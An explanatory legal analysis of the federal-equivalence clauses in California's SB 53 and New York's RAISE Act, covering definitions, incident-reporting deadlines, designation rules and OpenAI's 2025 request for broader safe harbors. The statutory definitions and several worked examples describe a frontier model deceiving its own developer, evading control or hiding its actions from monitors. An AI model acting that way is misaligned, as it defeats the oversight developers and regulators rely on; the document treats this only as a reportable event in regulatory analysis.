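# Federal-equivalence and deemed-compliance clauses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

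## The two laws and the incident-reporting duty

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) are laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Each law requires the companies that train such models to publish their safety practices and to report certain serious incidents to a state agency. Each also has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state agency has designated. The state duties that such a standard would replace are nearly the same except for timing.

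### How the laws came about

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended, among other things, that developers report adverse events. SB 53 adopted part of that advice. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called this "a very light-touch approach". In response to opposition, lawmakers had already dropped a plan for independent audits and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

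New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly outside audit, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers pass agreed changes the next year, a common New York practice called a chapter amendment. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

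The amendment, S8828, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California's law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, California's reporting duty has applied for eleven months and New York's has not yet begun.

### Whom the laws cover

The main definitions in the two laws are almost word for word the same, as shown by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). Both define a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, a general purpose and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.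 A company could therefore exceed the threshold by modifying a model that began below it, as Cooley stresses to firms that modify other companies' models.

A frontier developer is a person, including a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The definition does not depend on public release, so it covers a company that keeps its frontier model for its own use and one whose first frontier model is still in training.

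A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are persons under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group's combined revenue exceeds that threshold. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

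Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that this territorial limit may make New York's law better able to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restrains states from burdening trade across their borders. The limit probably matters little in practice for the leading companies, since a model they offer nationwide is also available in New York.

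### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Both laws build their idea of danger on the term "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. One is scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other is cause. The harm must arise from a model doing one of these things:

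- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Both statutes require harm on the specified scale and one of the three kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists these as though any one were enough. A chatbot whose bad medical advice hurt many people, one at a time, would not pose a catastrophic risk in this sense. A model that cut share values by billions of dollars would not either, because both laws exclude losses in equity value. They also exclude risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially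 contribute to that harm.

A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of four things:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their modification or removal, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (in the statutes' words, "harm resulting from" its materialization);
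3. loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list of critical safety incidents is narrower than the name suggests. In both states, the theft of a leading model's weights does not qualify by itself if nobody has yet been hurt. SB 53's separate whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also covers theft of weights leading only to property damage, but that definition does not apply to the reporting duty.

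The first and third kinds have no minimum number of victims, so an injury to one person is enough. The second is less clear. The laws define catastrophic risk by its scale, so the natural reading is that the harm must reach that scale too. But the words "harm resulting from" leave some room to argue that a smaller harm from the same sort of event would qualify.

The fourth kind of incident may well be the most common in practice, because it requires no harm, while the others require injury or large-scale harm. It also leaves the most to the developer's judgment, so two careful companies could disagree about the same logs. Staff have to decide whether a model's behavior was deceptive, whether it was aimed at the company's own controls, and whether it shows that catastrophic risk has "materially" increased.

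### The four core duties

Incident reports are one of four main duties that the two laws share.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Publish, follow and yearly review a document on how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, secures model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish a model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts when deploying it; large frontier developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
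| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Send the state agency, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report each critical safety incident to the state agency |

The framework and transparency-report requirements in the two laws are almost identical, though the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as fully identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text. A California developer may also set another reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries by writing to the state, while a New York developer needs the agency's agreement.

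Each law also has provisions that the other lacks. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a statement of their ownership and contact details and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Under the equivalence clauses, a designated federal standard could substitute only for the incident-reporting duty, not for these provisions or the first three duties in the table.

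### What a developer must report, and when

A California developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. In New York the limit is 72 hours. According to the official text of the section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), this period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

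The section joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which governs when they fall on different days. The earlier date is the sensible reading, because the reasonable-belief test would have no effect if a developer could wait for the later one. That reading also prevents a company from delaying the start of the reporting period by putting off its formal conclusion as evidence accumulates. California's act has no comparable language and does not define discovery.

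In a hypothetical case, engineers find odd log entries on March 1. By March 3 they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An internal review confirms this on March 10. New York's report is due on March 6. California's is due on March 18 if the company "discovered" the incident when the evidence became sufficient, and on March 25 if discovery means confirmation. Either way, New York's report is due at least twelve days before California's. From January 2027, a company under both laws will in effect have to organize its reporting around New York's deadline.

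Both states have the same separate rule for emergencies. When a developer learns that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Depending on the nature of the incident, that may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and it need not be the agency that receives ordinary reports.

Commentators disagree about whether this rule replaces the ordinary deadline or adds to it. Future of Privacy Forum describes New York's 72 hours as "shortened to 24 hours" in an emergency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read California's version as an additional duty. In its example, a developer whose model had helped someone make a bioweapon would alert law enforcement at once, because the police can respond faster, and would still have 15 days to report to the state's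 emergency office. The committee's reading fits the wording better, since the two disclosures can go to different recipients. New York's text is similar enough that the same reading should apply there, though a California committee's view does not bind New York's courts.

Each state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model. Neither statute requires the developer to explain the cause or the remedy. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to. Members of the public can also submit reports. The agencies must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. California also encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models below the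 frontier threshold, but New York's section does not mention such reports.

New York's requirements may grow because the RAISE Act lets its regulator make rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S8828, lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the additional items the regulator may consider requiring. Cooley finds no similar grant of rulemaking power to California's agency.

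### Who receives the reports and who enforces the duty

In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers and members of the public file them through a secure portal on the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The internal-use summaries go through the same portal.

New York first planned to use a similar body, its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The 2026 amendment moved the job to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment. The office is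 now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and it opened registration for large frontier developers on November 10, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Each state's attorney general, rather than either agency, can sue companies that fail to report and seek civil penalties. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit for this purpose on November 17, 2026, and was still hiring for it. In both states, the penalty provisions name only large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must file the same reports.

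### Preemption and voluntary deference

These state requirements apply only as long as federal law does not preempt, or displace, them. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. It can also be implied, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Preemption* (2019), when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, when nobody could comply with both sets of rules, or when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Preemption is a real possibility, since by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

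Under an equivalence clause, unlike preemption, the state chooses to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own and sets the conditions for doing so. Preemption can remove a state duty even if the federal rule is weaker or there is no federal duty at all, while these clauses require the federal standard to be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A state might offer this to spare companies a second set of reporting rules for the same event without giving up the protection it enacted. It may also hope to influence federal rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that SB 53's clause "may lay the framework for a national standard" for reporting such events.

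## How the equivalence clauses work, step by step

A federal reporting rule, however strict, can satisfy either state's law only after the state agency designates it and the developer notifies the agency that it will follow the rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* accurately outlines the process in three steps: the state identifies a qualifying federal standard, the developer elects to use it, and compliance with it then satisfies the state duty. Much of the clauses' effect, however, depends on their exact wording.

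California's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives their full text. New York's is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

### Which federal texts qualify

Each clause sets two conditions for designation. The federal text must contain requirements or standards for critical safety incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

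The federal text can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it only has to "impose" or "state" its standards. A voluntary federal guide to incident reporting could therefore qualify even though federal law doesn't require companies to follow it.

Both clauses add that the federal text need not require reports to the state. This provision appears among the conditions but works as a clarification. Without it, an opponent of a designation could argue that a rule sending reports only to a federal agency can never be equivalent to a duty to inform the state.

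The purpose condition excludes federal texts that call for similar reports for other reasons. A securities rule that made companies disclose serious incidents to investors would probably fail, however short its deadline. A federal AI law with several aims should pass if addressing catastrophic risk is one of them, since neither clause requires that to be the only purpose.

New York and California compare the federal text with slightly different parts of their own laws. New York uses subdivision 3 of its section, which contains the 72-hour deadline, the 24-hour emergency disclosure and the option to amend a report. California uses the incident-reporting requirements of all of section 22757.13, which also lists what a report must contain. If a federal form did not ask whether an incident arose from the company's internal use of a model, the omission would not matter under the wording of New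 York's test, but it could count against designation in California. Even in California, this is arguable, because the list describes the reporting mechanism that Cal OES must set up and does not address developers directly.

An agency may designate "one or more" federal texts. This most naturally means that each text must meet all the conditions by itself, so the agency could not combine one document with a suitable ordinary deadline and another that covers emergencies. The wording could arguably be read to allow such a combination.

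Each agency can designate only federal texts, not the European Union's code of practice, another state's law or a private technical standard. California therefore cannot accept New York's reporting rule in place of its own, even though New York's 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days. A company that reports an incident to New York must still file a separate report in California.

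The exclusion of foreign and private standards looks deliberate, because both acts refer to such standards elsewhere. They require large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. A foreign or private standard could enter an equivalence clause only if a federal document adopted it and the state then designated that document.

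### Designation and the declaration of intent

The agency designates a federal standard by adopting a regulation. An informal letter or a notice on its website would not be enough, and a developer cannot rely on its own view that a federal rule is as strict as the state's. Under both clauses, the agency "may" adopt such a regulation, so it can decline to do so even when a federal standard meets every condition.

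Once a federal standard is designated, a developer can keep reporting directly to the state or use the federal standard instead. To use the federal standard, it must declare its intent to the agency. Neither clause requires the agency to approve the declaration, and the law firm Davis Polk describes New York's version simply as a notification. The clauses set no form, deadline or waiting period, and they allow any frontier developer to declare, whatever its revenue.

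California has no visible procedure for these declarations yet. The Cal OES portal page lists only incident reports and internal-use summaries as documents developers can submit. Developers won't need a procedure until there is a designated federal standard to choose.

A developer that has already missed a state deadline probably cannot fix the violation by declaring late. Deemed compliance begins only "after" the developer has declared, and neither clause makes it retroactive. The declaration also appears to cover the developer's incident reporting in general, so the developer would not need to file a new one for each incident.

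### What deemed compliance covers

Once a developer has declared its intent, the law treats it as meeting the state duty "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Under this wording, a developer that meets the whole federal standard complies fully with the state duty, even where the federal text is somewhat weaker. The main safeguard against such gaps is the agency's decision whether to designate the federal standard.

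On a narrower reading, "to the extent" preserves any state requirement that has no federal counterpart. If a designated standard lacked a 24-hour emergency rule, for example, the state's rule would still apply. The wording supports this reading less well, and under it every developer would have to repeat the comparison the agency made when it designated the standard. Still, a careful company facing an imminent danger to life would alert the authorities within 24 hours under either reading.

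California deems the developer compliant with "this section", meaning all of section 22757.13, while New York deems it compliant only with subdivision 3. The practical difference is small despite California's broader wording, because section 22757.13 requires developers only to file ordinary incident reports and make emergency disclosures. The rest of the section instructs state officials, describes the reporting system or encourages further reports.

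New York needed the narrower wording because it arranged its statute differently. California put the duty to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments in section 22757.12, which the equivalence clause doesn't cover. New York put that duty in section 1422, alongside incident reporting. If it had copied California's phrase "this section", a company following a federal incident-reporting rule could have claimed that it no longer had to send the summaries. New York named subdivision 3 instead, which kept the exemption about as broad as California's.

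The states differ more sharply over whether developers must send them copies of federal incident reports. A developer using the federal route in New York must send the New York office a copy of each incident report that the federal standard requires, at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. California has no such rule, so Cal OES might learn of an incident only if a federal agency or someone else passed on the information.

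Both acts provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them. A report to Cal OES or the New York office therefore does not satisfy a federal duty, even though following a federal standard can satisfy a state one.

### Breach of the federal standard

A developer that has declared its intent to comply with a designated federal standard violates the state act if it fails to meet that standard. It must therefore meet the federal deadline under state law, even where the state's own deadline is longer. In California, a company that chose a 72-hour federal standard and reported an incident on the fifth day would violate SB 53, although the act normally allows 15 days.

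This rule matters most for guidance. A voluntary federal document has no legal force of its own, but state law binds a developer to it once the developer declares it will use it. The developer still chooses this obligation and can give it up.

The wording on breach may be too broad, because it refers to the standards and requirements of the designated text without limiting them to incident reporting. On a literal reading, if a state designated a whole federal AI law that also required safety testing, a failure to test would also violate the state act. A court would probably limit the provision to reporting, since that is the subject of the clause. The agency could avoid the problem by designating only the reporting provisions of the federal law.

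### How the federal route ends

A developer can leave the federal route by declaring to the agency that it revokes its earlier declaration. It does not have to give a reason or advance notice. It must then report directly to the state again. Withdrawing does not erase an earlier breach, because the failure was a violation when it occurred.

The state agency may choose whether to designate a federal standard, but it "shall" revoke a designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions. That might happen if a federal agency lengthened its deadline or stopped requiring reports. Revocation closes the federal route for everyone.

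Deemed compliance continues until the agency revokes its regulation. Neither clause sets a deadline for revocation, so a weakened federal standard could still satisfy the state duty for a time. Neither clause has a transition rule for incidents that straddle the revocation date.

| Feature | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that may designate | Cal OES | The New York office |
| Eligible texts | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents | Same |
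| State rules used for comparison | Incident-reporting requirements of section 22757.13 | Requirements of section 1422, subdivision 3 |
| Required purpose | Assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk | Same |
| How the agency designates | By regulation, at its discretion | Same |
| How the developer opts in | Declaration of intent | Same |
| Reach of deemed compliance | All of section 22757.13 | Subdivision 3 only |
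| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Required at the time of the federal filing |
| Breach of the federal standard | Violation of the state act | Same |
| Developer's withdrawal | At any time, by declaration | Same |
| Conditions no longer met | Cal OES must revoke the designation | The New York office must revoke the designation |

### A worked example

Suppose a federal agency adopts a rule on AI incidents, effective March 1, 2027. The rule uses the states' definition of a critical safety incident, and its stated purpose is to detect catastrophic risk. Developers must report to the federal agency within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The rule also copies the states' 24-hour emergency disclosure requirement. The table tracks one developer covered by both state laws; every date and event in it is invented.

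| Date | Event | Effect in California | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The federal rule takes effect | The developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days | The developer must still report to the New York office within 72 hours |
| July 1, 2027 | Both states' designations take effect | No change for a developer that has not declared | Same |
| July 15, 2027 | The developer files a declaration with each agency | It may now comply through the federal rule | Same, but it must copy its federal reports to the New York office |
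| September 7, 2027, 9 a.m. | The developer has enough evidence that a model deceived its monitors in a reportable way, with no imminent danger to life | The federal report is due by 9 a.m. on September 10; California's own deadline would have been September 22 | The federal report is due by 9 a.m. on September 10, the same as New York's own deadline |
| September 9, 2027, 4 p.m. | The developer reports to the federal agency | It has complied and sends Cal OES nothing | It has met the federal standard and must send a copy at the same time |
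| January 10, 2028 | The federal agency lengthens its deadline to ten days | The designation can stand, because ten days is still stricter than 15 | The New York office must revoke, because ten days is far longer than 72 hours |
| March 1, 2028 | New York's revocation takes effect | No change | The developer must again report directly to the New York office within 72 hours |
| June 1, 2028 | The federal agency repeals its rule | Cal OES must revoke its designation | No change |
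| August 1, 2028 | California's revocation takes effect | The developer must again report directly to Cal OES within 15 days | No change |

Before the designations, the developer would have owed three reports on the September incident, one to the federal agency and one to each state. Under the federal route, it sends one report to the federal agency and a copy to New York.

If the developer had filed late, on September 12, it would have violated both state acts as well as the federal rule. September 12 is ten days before California's ordinary deadline, so a report to Cal OES that day would have been on time if the company had never filed a declaration in California.

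The right to withdraw could soften this in California. On September 9, the developer could have revoked its California declaration and regained the state's longer deadline of September 22. It would still have owed the federal report by September 10, because withdrawal affects only state law. Withdrawing would not help in New York, where the state deadline is also 72 hours.

The weeks between January 10 and March 1, 2028 are harder to analyze. Suppose the developer learns of another incident on February 1 and reports it to the federal agency on February 9. The report is within the new federal limit but well past 72 hours. If New York's regulation designated the federal rule as amended from time to time, such a report satisfies New York law until the revocation takes effect. If the regulation designated only the version in force in July 2027, the developer has violated the state act. The New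 York office could prevent this uncertainty by specifying the version when it designates the rule.

California has a similar interval from June 1 to August 1, when the federal rule has been repealed but the state's designation is still in effect. A company probably cannot meet the standards of a repealed rule, particularly if no federal office will accept its reports. The safe course would be to withdraw the declaration on June 1 and report any new incident to Cal OES.

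### The separate rule for system cards

Both acts also contain a deemed-compliance rule unrelated to federal law. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It does not need to publish a separate report if it includes the required information in a larger document, such as the system card or model card that developers often publish at that point to describe the model and its testing. California's rule is in section 22757.12(c)(3). New York's is in section 1421(3)(c), which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* reproduces.

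The rule changes the form of the disclosure but not its content. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a contact method. Large frontier developers must add to these basic facts summaries that also cover the results of their risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. The acts put the basic facts and the summaries in separate paragraphs, and a card satisfies only the paragraph whose information it contains. If a large developer's card gave all the basic facts but omitted the role of outside evaluators, the developer would still have to publish that information.

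A developer can use a system card without getting agency approval or filing a declaration, but the card cannot replace an incident report. Developers have been able to use this rule in California since January 1, 2026, but they cannot use the state's equivalence clause until Cal OES designates a federal law, regulation, or guidance document.

### California's instruction to align definitions

Another SB 53 provision on federal law concerns whom the act covers. Under Section 22757.14, the California Department of Technology must annually review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

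In making its recommendations, the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department "shall align" with it to the extent that the definition is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. This duty to align does not cover definitions found only in federal guidance or international standards.

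If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, for instance, the department would normally have to recommend raising California's threshold from 10^26 to match. It could decline if the new figure would defeat the act's purposes, say by excluding most models at the frontier. Whatever the department recommended, the threshold would remain at 10^26 until the legislature amended it.

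The California Department of Technology's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited public input on the three definitions, with a cutoff of June 1, 2026. The State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed report as of August 2026.

This review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so it cannot remove a mismatch between state and federal law over which events a company must report. Cal OES would have to deal with it when deciding whether to designate the federal standard. New York has no equivalent instruction. From 2028, the New York office's annual report must include any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act, but the office need not follow federal definitions.

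A developer below the federal threshold might still be able to use the equivalence clause. For example, California's act would cover a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, but the federal law, with its hypothetical threshold, would not. The clause applies to developers that comply with a federal text's requirements and to those that meet its stated standards. That wording seems to let the company follow the federal reporting rules voluntarily, provided that the federal agency would accept its reports.

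## The case for counting federal agreements and the EU code

The equivalence clauses cover only federal texts and only incident reporting. While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California for something much broader. The company's chief global affairs officer made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom dated August 11, 2025. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to consider a frontier developer compliant with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

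- entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models;
- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

Lehane did not name SB 53, but it was the pending bill on frontier-model safety, and the request made no exception for any state duty. At the time, the bill required large developers to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish their risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days and, from 2030, hire an outside auditor every year. Penalties were up to $10 million. Under the proposal, a developer that had signed a qualifying federal agreement or the EU code would have satisfied all of these requirements. OpenAI already had a commitment with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the EU code, so it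 would have qualified with little or no further effort.

### OpenAI's reasons

Lehane's main argument was that the EU code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. On this view, a company that had prepared safety documents for European regulators would gain nothing by preparing another set for California with different definitions and deadlines. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day. With about 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures, the company feared that some would become a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation "without improving safety".

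He also argued that the federal government and the EU could do safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do". Some tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, may need sensitive information and national-security specialists, so states should encourage developers to work with the agencies that have them. This is the best part of the case, because agreements with CAISI are voluntary and companies would have more reason to sign one if it also settled their obligations in California. Federal experts might then test models they would otherwise never see.

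Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller companies from requirements that large companies can more easily bear. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. But California could exempt small companies without recognizing any outside standard.

Finally, Lehane wanted California to align with the standards of leading democracies, including the United States and the EU. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. This argument is weak. SB 53 applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they are based, as Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, explained at a September hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy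 and Consumer Protection* (2025). The state might struggle to enforce the law against a company in China, but excusing an American company that had signed the EU code would not make that easier.

### What a signature commits a company to

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In the code's safety and security chapter, providers of the most capable models commit to writing a risk-management framework, assessing each model and sending the results to the EU's AI Office.

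They also undertake to report serious incidents. As published in July 2025, the code sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Event | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

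The EU code's incident-reporting rules are in some respects stricter than those in the final SB 53. The code requires developers to report stolen model weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt, while SB 53 does not require them to report such a theft. But SB 53 covers incidents in which a model deceives its own developer, and the code probably does not, because its categories all depend on harm or a security breach.

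California's larger loss would have been public information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the code requires them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Otherwise, the documents go to the regulator.

An agreement with CAISI commits a company to much less. Lehane described OpenAI's commitment as working with the agency on evaluations of models' "national security-related capabilities". That lets federal experts test a model, but it does not by itself oblige the company to publish a safety framework, report an incident or protect an employee who raises concerns. CAISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to act on the results.

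Suppose a company with such an agreement discovers that one of its models has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors, in a way that would count as a critical safety incident. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company would not have to tell California, and it would not have to tell CAISI either unless its agreement covered incidents as well as tests. California would have given up the company's duty to report in return for its promise to cooperate with testing, which might have taken place months before the incident.

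### Which objections hold

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay published in early September 2025, attacks the letter at length, but several passages it presents as quotations are not in the letter. One of these makes OpenAI's request look more modest than it was. In that passage, OpenAI wanted California to recognize "compliance" with outside frameworks, but Lehane asked the state to recognize companies that "sign onto" them.

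Under the letter's wording, a company could sign the EU code, break its commitments and still count as compliant in California. The EU might decide not to act, and California would have no violation to pursue. This objection is correct, but the state could have answered it by requiring companies to follow the code as well as sign it.

The objection that voluntary commitments can lapse also holds for CAISI's agreements. A company could leave its agreement, or the agency could lose interest in testing, and Lehane did not propose what should then happen to the company's status in California. The objection is weaker for the EU code, because a company that withdrew would still have to obey the AI Act in Europe. But the AI Act protects Californians only indirectly. A company could release a model in the United States and not in Europe, and its signature on the code would be little evidence of how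 it had handled that model.

Enforcement is harder to fix. California's attorney general could not have sued a company for breaking an agreement with CAISI or a commitment under the EU code unless the legislature had made such a breach a violation of state law, as SB 53 now does for designated federal standards. Even then, the state might need documents held by the AI Office in Brussels to prove a breach of the EU code, and a California court might read the code differently from EU officials. Evidence about a CAISI evaluation could be classified.

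The most serious problem is that the instruments serve different purposes. *The Safe Harbor Trap* accepts that California should not test models against classified threats. But the state does not need classified information to receive incident reports, require companies to publish safety documents or protect whistleblowers. Lehane's point about expertise supports leaving testing to the federal government, but SB 53 never required state officials to test models, and the point is a poor reason to drop the state's other requirements. Relief from those requirements might well have persuaded more companies to work with CAISI, but California would have given up its entire law in exchange.

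Other parts of the essay are less convincing. It treats the letter partly as a demand for federal preemption, although Lehane asked California itself to grant the relief. It also discusses OpenAI's lobbying and motives, which have little bearing on whether the proposal would work.

The essay's central distinction is between harmonization and substitution. Under harmonization, governments align definitions and reduce duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one framework automatically counts as compliance with another, which leaves the second without independent authority. Substitution describes OpenAI's proposal fairly well. But a state can combine the two by accepting an outside standard in place of its own rule and still punishing companies that break that standard, as California did a few days later.

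### How the clause entered SB 53

The September 2, 2025 version of the bill, dated three weeks after the letter, contained no equivalence clause. The Assembly floor analysis of that version described reporting to the attorney general but mentioned no federal alternative. The Assembly amended the bill again on September 5, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The new text contained the clause as enacted.

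Compared with the proposal in Lehane's letter, the clause was narrow.

| Question | OpenAI's proposal | SB 53 from September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside instruments count? | Agreements with federal agencies; the EU code and similar frameworks | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents |
| Must they match the state's rules? | No test proposed | Yes, they must be substantially equivalent or stricter |
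| What must the developer do? | Sign | Declare its intent and meet the standard |
| Which state duties are satisfied? | All state requirements | Incident reporting |
| What if the developer breaks its commitment? | No state consequence proposed | It violates the state act |

The legislature thus accepted that compliance elsewhere could count in California, but it rejected most of the ways OpenAI wanted to apply that idea. An agreement between CAISI and one company is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document, so Cal OES cannot designate it. If CAISI published guidance on incident reporting, Cal OES could consider designating it. Any frontier developer could then use the designated guidance, with or without a CAISI agreement.

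The same amendments gave foreign and international standards only a smaller role, as material for developers' safety frameworks and for the California Department of Technology's review of definitions. They also added the instruction to align those definitions with federal law. The September 2 text had assigned updates to the definition of a large developer to the attorney general, and had only required the attorney general to take federal and international thresholds into account.

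Two other changes on September 5 affected how the clause would work. One extended the duty to report incidents from large developers to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, despite OpenAI's request to spare smaller companies. All frontier developers can also use the equivalence clause.

The other change narrowed the state's reporting duty, which made it easier for a federal standard to match, since the test for designation compares the federal text with California's own requirements. Under the September 2 text, developers would have had to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The amendments removed the duty to report reaching a threshold and limited the duty to report unauthorized access to cases of death or injury.

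### Whether OpenAI's letter caused the clause

The available evidence does not establish a connection between the letter and the clause, though one is plausible because the clause appeared 25 days after the letter and dealt with the same subject.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list, which the committee did not present as complete, did not include the equivalence clause. Elsewhere, the committee described the clause as a possible basis for a national reporting standard, without crediting anyone for the idea. The Assembly floor analysis of the September 5 version omitted the clause from its summary of major provisions, and the Senate floor analysis omitted it from its summary of the amendments.

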